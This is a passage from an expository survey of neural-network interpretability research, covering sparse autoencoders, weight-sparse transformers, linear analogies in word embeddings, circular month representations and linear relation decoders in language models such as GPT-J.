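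Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 publicly available transcoders, which are learned replacements for MLP layers. They looked for features whose input and output weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activity. These features recurred when the transcoder was retrained. The other features varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. Dictionaries therefore partly recover the neuron code they were meant to replace. The remaining features may capture something real, but another training run could divide it differently.

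SAEs for images raise similar doubts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of SAE on the outputs of three image networks, using three image datasets. The SAEs' reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations. The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model read captions of small image patches and predict how strongly each patch activated a feature. The average correlation between the predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

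Most of the standard measures of SAE quality did not correlate strongly with one another, and none correlated strongly with this score. In theory, sparse features should have nearly orthogonal directions, but the sparser SAEs had directions that overlapped more. Part of the problem may be the new score, since captions discard visual detail. A small survey, which covered only two features, gives the score weak support. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

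### Networks trained to be more localist

One can also train a network so that its concepts are less tangled from the start, instead of untangling them afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

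Sparse weight matrices give even the residual stream a preferred set of axes, because rotating the stream would make the matrices dense. Each neuron can also read from and write to only a few coordinates, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many of them.

Gao and colleagues designed 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is active for both kinds of opening quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type.

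This very clean circuit is localist for two attributes, being a quote and the type of quote. It represents single quotes by combining these attributes, so even here no neuron represents single quotes alone.

Gao and colleagues also trained maps between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the quote-type coordinate in the sparse model and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A concept that has its own coordinate in one network can thus correspond to a direction over many coordinates in another.

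Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. In more complex tasks, they still spread concepts over several units that also did other things, although less than ordinary models did.

A more basic objection is that the full model may not use the small circuit that pruning finds. Pruning searches for any subset of units that performs the task, and that subset may work only because the other units have been removed. A replication on simple English stories reproduced the smaller circuits in most comparisons, but it also found circuits for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Some units also had different meanings in the pruned and full models. In another task, the full model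 usually handled sentences with two names of the same gender correctly, but many circuits pruned on names of opposite genders got them wrong.

The replication replaced removed activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The replication's results are also stronger evidence against the pruning procedure than against sparse training. In one case, Gao and colleagues used a circuit to correctly predict an error in the full model. Their circuit for nested lists stores nesting depth as an average over all preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal, and the unpruned model did close long nested lists incorrectly. The objection applies less to Arora and colleagues, because they ranked neurons by attribution instead of searching for a subset that performs well, and they changed the Texas neurons in an otherwise intact model.

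Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, proposes a setting that would make a language model more or less localist. The training objective penalises attention weights that connect to groups of token positions, called blocks. Diederich proves that a penalty above a certain threshold confines each attention head to a single block, assuming the correct block already has a clear advantage over the others. Because the blocks group token positions rather than neurons, a concept within a block could still be a pattern over many neurons.

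## Relations as differences along shared attribute directions

In the attribute code for coloured shapes, the step from red to green is the same vector for every shape, because it changes only the colour attribute. Thorpe designed that code by hand. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, showed that a network can learn something similar from facts about two families.

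### Learning attributes from family trees

One family tree contains twelve English people and the other twelve Italians, and both trees have the same structure. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, yield 104 facts, including that Victoria's husband is James. The network receives a person and a relationship and has to turn on the output unit for every person who fits.

Each person and each relationship has its own input unit, so the inputs don't encode which people are alike. The 24 person units feed into only six units in the next layer, and the 12 relationship units feed into another six, so the network has to represent each person as a pattern over six units. Three further layers combine this pattern with the one for the relationship and produce the answer.

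After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. One of the six person units mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The code is thus localist for at least three attributes and distributed for people. None of these attributes appears in the facts. English people had patterns very similar to those of their Italian counterparts, so the network could apply what it learned from one tree to the other.

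None of the six units encoded a person's sex, even though the task involved relationships such as father and aunt. Hinton attributes this to the twelve relationship words, each of which already determines the sex of the answer. One of the relationship units encoded the answer's sex. The network could have used the starting person's sex if the task had included a word like "spouse". A network may therefore not encode an attribute that seems obvious to people if the task doesn't require it.

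Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four remaining facts. It got all four right the first time and three the second. Simple correlations between people would have failed on this test, because the person in each test fact had never appeared with the correct answer during training. Still, four facts make a very small test. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton later reported better generalisation on a family task with a method that represents each relation as a matrix.

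In Hinton's network, a relation is a set of rules about attributes. For example, a husband is in the same generation as his wife, so a unit that detects both "old person" and "relationship between people of the same age" can turn on "old" in the answer. Each such rule applies to many facts. But the network computes the answer through a nonlinear layer rather than simply adding a vector for "husband" to the vector for Victoria.

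### Constant offsets between words

Addition turned out to work surprisingly well for word embeddings. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from a recurrent language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They noticed that the difference between "apple" and "apples" was similar to the difference between "car" and "cars", and proposed that each relation has a constant offset. To complete "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?", one computes

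$$y = b + (a^* - a)$$

and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with $y$. The best-known example is that "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen".

Their main test had 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" The largest vectors, with 1,600 dimensions, gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time. Accuracy was much higher on verbs (62.2%) than on nouns (29.2%) or adjectives (23.9%). Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, reached at most 16.5% when trained on the same text.

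A second test covered 69 relations of meaning, such as the one between "clothing" and "shirt", and involved ranking word pairs by how well they exemplified each relation. The offset method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.275 with the correct ones, which is weak but higher than the previous best system's 0.230. Nobody had trained the network to do analogies, so even partial success suggested that relations have directions in the embedding space.

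### What the analogy test measures

The standard analogy test is easier than it looks, because researchers usually exclude the three input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule and tested vectors from word2vec, a widely used embedding method, on a later set of 19,544 analogies. The nearest word to $y$ was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. For example, adding the difference between "debug" and "debugging" to "scream" will usually lead back to "scream".

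With the input words excluded, the method was 60% accurate in one of Linzen's three embedding spaces. But choosing the nearest neighbour of $b$, ignoring $a$ and $a^*$, was about 24% accurate overall and 70% accurate on plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still 45% accurate on plurals, probably because a noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour, so the method can find it whether the offset is added or subtracted.

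Linzen also reversed the questions. Going from "screaming" to "scream" uses the same offset with the opposite sign, so a consistent offset should work equally well in both directions. Reversal lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. Each state has many cities, which could explain that drop, but accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country in that category has one capital.

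Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that two better-performing methods also depend on how similar the words are, and argued against offsets as a model of linguistic relations. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separate that conclusion from the flaws in the test. Write $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$ for the two offsets, where $b^*$ is the correct answer. Apart from the vectors' lengths, the score of the correct answer is

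$$(b + o_a) \cdot b^* = b \cdot b^* + o_a \cdot o_b + o_a \cdot b.$$

The first term measures the similarity between the two words in a pair, such as France and Paris. Only the second term compares the offsets, and the third does not depend on $b^*$. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the first term was much larger on average than the others across 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The second was small but always positive.

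The same algebra explains why the unrestricted test so often returns $b$. For word vectors of length 1, $b^*$ scores higher than $b$ only if

$$o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - b \cdot b^*.$$

The squared length of $o_b$ is $2(1 - b \cdot b^*)$. If both offsets have the same length, the condition therefore requires a cosine above 1/2, so the offsets must point within 60 degrees of each other. Random directions in 300 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.06, so two offsets with a cosine of 0.3 would fail this demanding test despite being far more closely aligned than chance would produce.

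Chance is also the wrong baseline. If all country names lie in one region of the embedding space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the offset from France to Beijing. Such a space distinguishes countries from capitals without encoding which capital belongs to which country. Fournier and colleagues therefore compare the offsets of correct pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their score is the probability that two correct offsets are more similar than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference.

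They conclude that some of the apparent success of word embeddings may come from classes of words lying in separate regions, but that several standard embeddings do encode the correct pairings to some extent. This supports a weaker version of the original claim, in which relations tend to have shared directions but individual word pairs depart from them considerably.

### Why parallelograms appear

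If the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the one from "king" to "queen", the four words form a parallelogram. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this shape from the statistics of text. Methods such as word2vec learn from how often words occur near each other. Let $P(i)$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P(i,j)$ the probability that $i$ and $j$ occur together. The ratio

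$$M(i,j) = \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}$$

is 1 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts and larger for words that attract each other. Successful embedding methods choose vectors whose dot products approximate $\log M$.

The theory describes each word by $d$ binary attributes, such as royal or not royal. Attribute $k$ of word $i$ has the value $\alpha_i^k$, which is 1 or −1. Korchinski and colleagues assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others, so $M$ is a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest case, where both values of each attribute are equally common, the factor is $1 + s_k$ if the two words agree on attribute $k$ and $1 - s_k$ if they differ. The strength $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1.

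Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log M(i,j) = \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \gamma_k\, \alpha_i^k \alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k},$$

where $\delta$ is the same for every pair of words. If all combinations of attributes exist, there are $2^d$ words, and $\log M$ is a table with $2^d$ rows. But every row is a mixture of only $d + 1$ lists, namely one list of values for each attribute and one constant list. The table therefore has a rank of at most $d + 1$. With eight attributes, nine dimensions are enough for 256 words. Unequal attribute frequencies add more terms to the formula, but do not raise this limit.

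Apart from the constant, the vectors

$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,\alpha_i^1,\; \dots,\; \sqrt{\gamma_d}\,\alpha_i^d\right)$$

have exactly the required dot products. The embedding is an affine function of the attributes, which means a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Two pairs of words that differ in the same attributes, in the same direction, therefore have the same offset.

### King, queen, man and woman

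For example, suppose there are two attributes, royal and female, with invented strengths of $s = 0.8$ and $s = 0.6$. "King" and "queen" agree on the first and differ on the second, so they co-occur $1.8 \times 0.4 = 0.72$ times as often as chance predicts. "King" and "woman" differ on both, which gives $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. The formula gives $\gamma = \ln 3$ for royal and $\ln 2$ for female, whose square roots are 1.05 and 0.83. The last two columns of the table show the same vectors after a 45-degree rotation.

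| Word | Royal | Female | First rotated coordinate | Second rotated coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | −0.83 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| queen | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| man | −1.05 | −0.83 | −0.15 | −1.33 |
| woman | −1.05 | 0.83 | −1.33 | −0.15 |

Before the rotation, "king" − "man" + "woman" is (1.05, 0.83), which is exactly "queen". Gender has its own coordinate, and the offset from a male word to its female counterpart is (0, 1.67).

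After the rotation, neither coordinate represents gender alone. The first is high for "king", low for "woman" and close to zero for "queen" and "man". But the offset from "king" to "queen" is still the same as the offset from "man" to "woman", (−1.18, 1.18). The relation therefore keeps its own single direction, although that direction now uses both coordinates, which also encode royalty. The training objective depends only on dot products, so it scores the original and rotated versions equally.

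The exact result requires the logarithm. Approximating $M$ itself introduces another coordinate, proportional to the product of the two attributes, when the factors are multiplied out. In the example, this coordinate is 0.69 for "queen" and "man" and −0.69 for "king" and "woman", so "king" − "man" + "woman" gives −2.08 instead of the 0.69 for "queen". The four words no longer form a parallelogram because the extra coordinate depends on the combination of attributes, a little like a unit in the pair code. Approximating $M$ works well only when the attributes have weak and similar effects and the embedding has too few dimensions to include the products. Attributes that interact in real text would create similar terms even in $\log M$, which could be one reason real offsets are only roughly parallel.

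Korchinski and colleagues checked this prediction using word counts from Wikipedia and the analogies Linzen had used. Embeddings based on $\log M$ did better than those based on $M$. In simulations with eight attributes, $\log M$ gave perfect analogies once the embedding had at least eight dimensions. In simulations with 12 attributes, analogies remained very accurate even with moderate noise and only 15% of the 4,096 possible words. Too many dimensions reduced accuracy in noisy simulations, because the extra ones mostly encoded the noise.

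The theory also accounts for an odd finding from earlier work, that analogies still work after researchers remove every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen". In the model with eight attributes, removing all pairs that differ only in gender changes 256 of the table's 65,536 entries. The gender direction depends on how male and female words co-occur with everything else, so these few entries hardly affect it. Removing the pairs from the Wikipedia counts also reduced accuracy only slightly.

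The model does not account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes that form a hierarchy. It assumes that a list of attributes describes every word, so it explains how attributes become directions but not which attributes a real embedding contains.

### Months and the failure of fixed offsets

Some relations cannot have a fixed offset. If adding a vector $v$ turned each month into the next, twelve steps would lead from January back to January, so $12v$ would have to be zero. Then $v$ would be zero and all the months would have the same vector. The same problem affects "counterpart of the opposite sex", which leads from "king" to "queen" and back. The offset for gender works because it goes only from male to female.

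Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain what happens with months instead. They assume that how strongly two months attract each other in text depends only on the time between them. January and February should then have the same value of $M$ as November and December. Moving every month forward by one leaves such a table unchanged, and tables with this symmetry always have waves as their main patterns of variation. If $m$ numbers the months from 0 to 11, the embedding is

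$$w_m = \big(r_1 \cos 30^\circ m,\; r_1 \sin 30^\circ m,\; r_2 \cos 60^\circ m,\; r_2 \sin 60^\circ m,\; \dots\big).$$

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle. The next two go around a circle twice a year, and later ones oscillate faster. Karkada and colleagues found that the attraction between two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For exponential decay, they prove that the slowest wave has the largest radius, which is why plots of the two main dimensions show a circle.

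"Next month" is a rotation by 30 degrees in the first plane and by 60 degrees in the second. In the first plane, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so using the offset method there to complete "January is to February as July is to what?" gives June rather than August. The relation is still regular, because the same rotation works for every month, but a test for only a constant offset would not detect it.

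The months also share all their coordinates. In the first plane, a linear readout with a high enough threshold can pick out January's direction, but its cosine with February's is 0.87. The higher-frequency waves help to separate neighbouring months.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Both showed the predicted circle. They had to leave "May" out when finding the main dimensions of the word embeddings, because the word is also a verb. Gemma can use context to distinguish the two meanings, and its representations of the months became more circular in later layers. The theory predicts the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes better than their absolute sizes, partly because it assumes a table with no negative eigenvalues, while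 tables built from real text have some.

To find out where the circle comes from, the researchers set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The months' co-occurrence with other words provides the same information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, whereas adding number words such as "one" and "seventeen" was not. As with "king" and "queen", the geometry of a few words reflects their relations to many others.

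Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks around the two world wars, which have unusually many articles. The curve bends through many dimensions, but a linear probe can recover the year by combining several waves. Adding faster waves makes the result more precise. So a successful linear probe for dates does not show that the years lie along a straight line, or that moving a fixed distance along the probe's direction turns the vector for one year into the vector for another.

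### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from repeating sequences to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging words that leaves their co-occurrence table unchanged, and a group is a collection of such exchanges that one can combine and undo. They prove that the group determines the possible shapes of the embedding and the text determines the size of each component.

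In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the time between two months explained 87% of the variation in the table. The median angle between successive months was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with predictions of 30 and 60. The average cosine between predicted and actual month vectors was 0.96 over four dimensions, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months.

The second example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The assumption is that co-occurrence statistics stay the same when all chords are shifted by the same musical interval or turned upside down. This assumption explained 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. It predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. Predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The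 activations of a small transformer trained on chord sequences had a similar arrangement, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to predictions fitted to them.

For stars and constellations, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. Earlier work had found that language models represent 188 such objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found that five of the seven models also had the finer wave patterns that the theory predicts. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the best-fitting sphere matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled.

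Word counts from four star guides gave a weaker match, 0.55 against 0.22. The researchers chose these four from 24 astronomy books because their statistics reflected positions in the sky, so the result shows only that some texts contain the pattern. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind was enough to match the language model's result, and the model's training data could plausibly contain that much. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and extending them to transformers relies on the observed similarity. Most families of words may have no such symmetry.

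### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Codes built from shared attributes raise a difficult question about what counts as a concept's own direction. A thought experiment from interpretability research imagines a language model that represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. The 50 dimensions stand for attributes such as furriness, size and length of tail, and each animal is a particular combination of them:

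$$e_{\text{elephant}} = c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2 + \dots + c_{50}\, g_{50},$$

where the $g_k$ are the attribute directions and the $c_k$ are the elephant's values. Some circuits read animals, for instance to retrieve a fact about elephants. Others read attributes. One might use furriness to predict trouble for people with allergies, and another might use size for houses and economies as well as animals.

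An elephant has a direction that a circuit can read. Suppose the 50 attribute directions are orthogonal, every animal vector has length 1, and the attribute values are otherwise random. A typical attribute value and a typical cosine between two animals are then both about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. When only one animal is present, a readout along the elephant direction gives 1 for an elephant and usually between −0.3 and 0.3 for any other animal. A circuit with a threshold of 0.7 would almost never respond to the wrong animal, although real animals with similar attributes, such as horses and donkeys, would be harder to separate.

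The objection is that this model represents an elephant only by its attributes, so a rabbit with all the same attributes would have the same vector. To distinguish them, the model would need a separate label direction for each animal that stays the same whatever the animal looks like.

The code can still represent some unusual elephants as elephants. If the elephant's value for size is 0.3, changing it to −0.3 gives a tiny elephant, and the readout along the elephant direction falls only from 1 to 0.82. But if all the values have a magnitude of 0.14, reversing 25 of them brings the readout to about zero.

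The lack of a label would also matter when the model is trained on something new. Suppose it learns how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble and stores this as another attribute. New circuits might then read an elephant direction that includes the score, while older circuits would keep reading the original combination. A label would give both sets of circuits something in common to read. This argument isn't decisive, though, because further training can also shift the direction of a concept that has a label.

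The elephant has its own direction in the sense that circuits can read and use it, as they can the red circle's in the attribute code, but not in the sense that it can vary independently of the attributes. In a real network, researchers could look for a label by erasing all the attribute directions and training a new probe for elephants on what remains. If the probe fails on new examples, the code contains no label that a linear readout can find. Success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have found an attribute that the researchers forgot to erase.

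Also, no single dictionary describes both kinds of circuit simply. With a dictionary of animals, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants has one input, but a circuit that reads size needs a thousand, one for each animal. With a dictionary of attributes, the size circuit has one input and the elephant circuit has fifty.

Combining the two dictionaries does not solve the problem. If $a_i$ is the activation of animal $i$ and $b_k$ is the value of attribute $k$, each dictionary already accounts for the whole activation vector:

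$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{50} b_k g_k.$$

Adding both sums gives $2h$. Halving all the values corrects the total, but then the dictionary no longer contains the numbers that the circuits use. An elephant with a size of 0.3 would have a size entry of 0.15, and the size circuit would appear to get the other 0.15 from the "elephant" entry. Every circuit would again have many inputs.

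A sparse autoencoder would probably learn a feature for each animal rather than for each attribute. Representing an elephant with one animal feature adds 1 to the sparsity term, while using fifty attributes of 0.14 each adds about 7. "Size" might then be missing from the dictionary even though several circuits depend on it, so it would be wrong to conclude from its absence that the network has no size feature.

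The problem comes from assuming that the features a network uses must add up to its activations. Even if a linear readout can recover each feature as a single number, the features together may not sum to the activations. An alternative is to start from the weights, split the network's computation into simple circuits, and record the directions each circuit reads and writes. In the example, this would find both "elephant" and "size", because different circuits read them.

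The example is hypothetical, and it is unclear how often real networks work this way. Months are a plausible case. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use wave-like coordinates for addition, including addition that wraps around. A circuit that counts forward from January could use the coordinates all months share, while a circuit that stores a fact about January would need to pick out that one month.

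## Relations as linear maps, and the properties they share

A fixed offset cannot lead from "king" to "queen" and also from "queen" back to "king", but a matrix can do both. In the example with a royal and a female coordinate, the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

keeps the first coordinate and reverses the second. It turns "king", at (1.05, −0.83), into "queen", at (1.05, 0.83), and turns "queen" back into "king". A relation decoder combines a matrix with an offset:

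$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

where $s$ is the vector of a subject, such as France, and $o$ is the vector of the object, such as Paris. The offset method is the special case in which $W$ leaves every vector unchanged.

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, $W$ has almost 17 million entries, and an affine map can fit any 4,097 pairs exactly if their subjects are in general position. A decoder therefore shows little unless it works for new subjects. Even if it does, the relation may not have its own operator, because another relation's decoder might work just as well.

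### Linearising a model around a subject

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, avoided fitting a map to pairs. They took it from the model's own computation instead:

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the" and recorded $s$, the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer.
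2. They treated the rest of the computation as a function $F$ that turns $s$ into $o$, the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the next word.
3. They computed the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_i / \partial s_j$. It shows how a small change in each coordinate of the subject's vector changes each coordinate of the output.
4. They repeated this for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged the results.

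Near a subject $s_i$ with Jacobian $J_i$, the function is approximately $F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$. Averaging over the eight subjects gives

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big).$$

$W$ underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues list, the actual change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted change. They link this to the transformer's normalisation steps, which discard the scale of a vector. Their decoder therefore multiplies $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

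They scored the decoders in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the decoder's top word matches the model's. Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, one takes the output vector $o'$ of a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and changes the subject's vector by

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o).$$

The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top answer. $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that uses only the strongest directions of $W$, because a full inverse would greatly amplify the noise in the weak ones.

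### Where linear decoders work and where they fail

The dataset has 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. The tests used only pairs that the model got right. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 0.6 for almost half of the relations. It averaged 0.59 with $\beta = 2.25$, 0.43 without the correction, and 0.17 with $\beta = 0$, which makes the decoder ignore the subject. The table shows four relations, with ranges across several wordings of the prompt.

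| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 0.92–0.93 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Country to capital | 0.84–0.87 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.78–0.81 | 0.90 |
| Person to occupation | 0.41–0.46 | 0.55–0.58 |

No linear method exceeded 6% on the relation between companies and their chief executives, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The relations on which linear methods did worst were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such sets of answers are too large for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

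Using only an offset, without a matrix, did much worse than the full decoder, so these relations generally need more than the constant differences of word embeddings. For relations between word forms, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that a matrix without an offset does nearly as well as the full decoder in GPT-J and Llama 7B.

Decoders also did worse when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to the subject's initial embedding, so the early layers must add information about the subject. For the sport relation, decoding worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, then deteriorated sharply. The later layers may replace facts about the subject with information needed to predict the next word. When the sport came directly after the athlete's name in the prompt, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. *Relational Linear Properties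 in Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of probe on two models and also found that linearity depends on the layer, and that rephrasing the question affects it only slightly.

A model can represent the true answer even when it gives a different one. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, to get the model to repeat it. The model's top answer was true in 2% of cases, while a decoder applied to the model's hidden state at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer in 54%.

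### The constant and the subject term

A decoder has one part that depends on the subject, $\beta Ws$, and one that does not, $b$. To see how they interact, let $u_t$ be the vector with which the model scores a possible answer $t$. Leaving aside normalisation, the score is

$$u_t \cdot (\beta Ws + b) = \beta\, u_t \cdot Ws + u_t \cdot b.$$

The first term can give high scores to everything associated with Turkey, including Ankara, Istanbul and the lira, while the second can give high scores to capitals of any country. Ankara ranks first if it scores well on both, so the matrix need not contain anything specific to capitals.

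*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) tested this by exchanging parts between decoders in Olmo 3 7B. One pair of relations was a country's capital and its largest city, tested on 22 countries where these differ. The other was an athlete's sport and playing position, tested on 24 athletes. The table shows the number of correct answers. Its last column uses a subject term computed from the neutral prompt "… is known for", with no information about the relation.

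| Relation decoded | Own subject term | Subject term from the paired relation | Constant alone | Neutral subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 of 22 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Playing position | 19 of 24 | 21 | 7 | 18 |
| Sport | 22 of 24 | 21 | 6 | 21 |

The capital decoder's constant produced as many capitals when combined with the largest-city subject term as with the capital decoder's own subject term. The constant therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two relations, while the subject term contains facts about the country that both can use. The neutral term works less well for cities, so the relation in the prompt still matters somewhat. The paired relations are also very similar, so exchanging subject terms between capitals and currencies would be a harder test.

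Rohweder and colleagues also used neutral prompts to predict which relations have faithful decoders. For each subject, they measured how highly a readout from "… is known for" ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, even though the readout used no information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In three of these (GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B), decoding the subject's vector directly gave a better predictor, though only barely in Mistral 7B. How often the answers appear in Olmo's training data also predicted faithfulness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57.

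The exceptions show that the number of possible answers also matters. A decoder for the gender of a name can do well, although people are rarely "known for" their gender, because the decoder has only two possible answers. Decoders for people's fathers and mothers, which have hundreds of possible answers, did worse than the readout predicted.

Faithfulness can be misleading because the test checks only the first token of the answer. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A decoder could match all 54 without identifying any of the universities.

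### Forty-seven relations in under a million parameters

If relations share so much, their decoders should be compressible. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the same 47 relations. In GPT-J, storing a separate matrix for each relation takes $47 \times 4{,}096^2$ entries, or about 788 million.

They replaced the separate matrices with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that one multiplies together to produce the matrix for any relation. The simpler of their two designs amounts to

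$$W_r = P_{\text{out}} \left( \sum_k c_{r,k}\, C_k \right) P_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ reduces the subject's vector to a small number of coordinates, and $P_{\text{out}}$ expands the result to full size. All relations share the small matrices $C_k$ and differ only in the weights $c_{r,k}$, which the network computes by applying a linear map to an embedding of the relation. An extra coordinate that always equals 1 supplies the offset.

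For example, suppose that the network uses 100 coordinates for subjects, 100 for outputs and 8 shared matrices. It then has

$$4{,}096 \times (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 \times 8 \times 100 = 931{,}968$$

parameters, and eight weights specify each relation's decoder. Christ and colleagues trained such networks to predict the correct answers while keeping the language model fixed. Networks with fewer than a million parameters did better than decoders obtained with the Jacobian method, which scored 0.41 on average. They also did better than low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation, so the saving does not come only from each matrix being simple.

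The comparison with the Jacobian method somewhat favors the networks. Christ and colleagues' formula for that baseline omits the correction factor $\beta$, and the baseline's score is close to the 0.43 that Hernandez and colleagues obtained without the factor. With it, Hernandez and colleagues averaged 0.59. The networks were also trained on the correct answers, while the Jacobian method uses eight examples and no training.

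The networks might also be memorising answers, since their 931,968 parameters amount to about 85 for each of the dataset's roughly 11,000 pairs. On pairs left out of training, they did at least as well as always giving the relation's most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations. In a larger collection of 79 relations, they averaged 0.42 on new pairs, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. The networks do generalise, but much less impressively than they compress. When Christ and colleagues gave each subject and object a random vector, small networks could not learn even the training pairs, so they must rely on structure in the model's embeddings and cannot simply store a list of answers.

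### Testing decoders on other relations

Compression alone does not reveal what the relations have in common. Christ and colleagues therefore applied every decoder to the subjects of every other relation. If $f_j$ is the decoder for relation $j$, the result is a table with the entries

$$F_{j,l} = \text{accuracy of } f_j \text{ on the pairs of relation } l.$$

If every relation had its own operator, only the diagonal of this table would have high values. The original 47 relations come fairly close to this pattern because Hernandez and colleagues chose mostly unrelated ones, but several off-diagonal entries still exceed 0.7.

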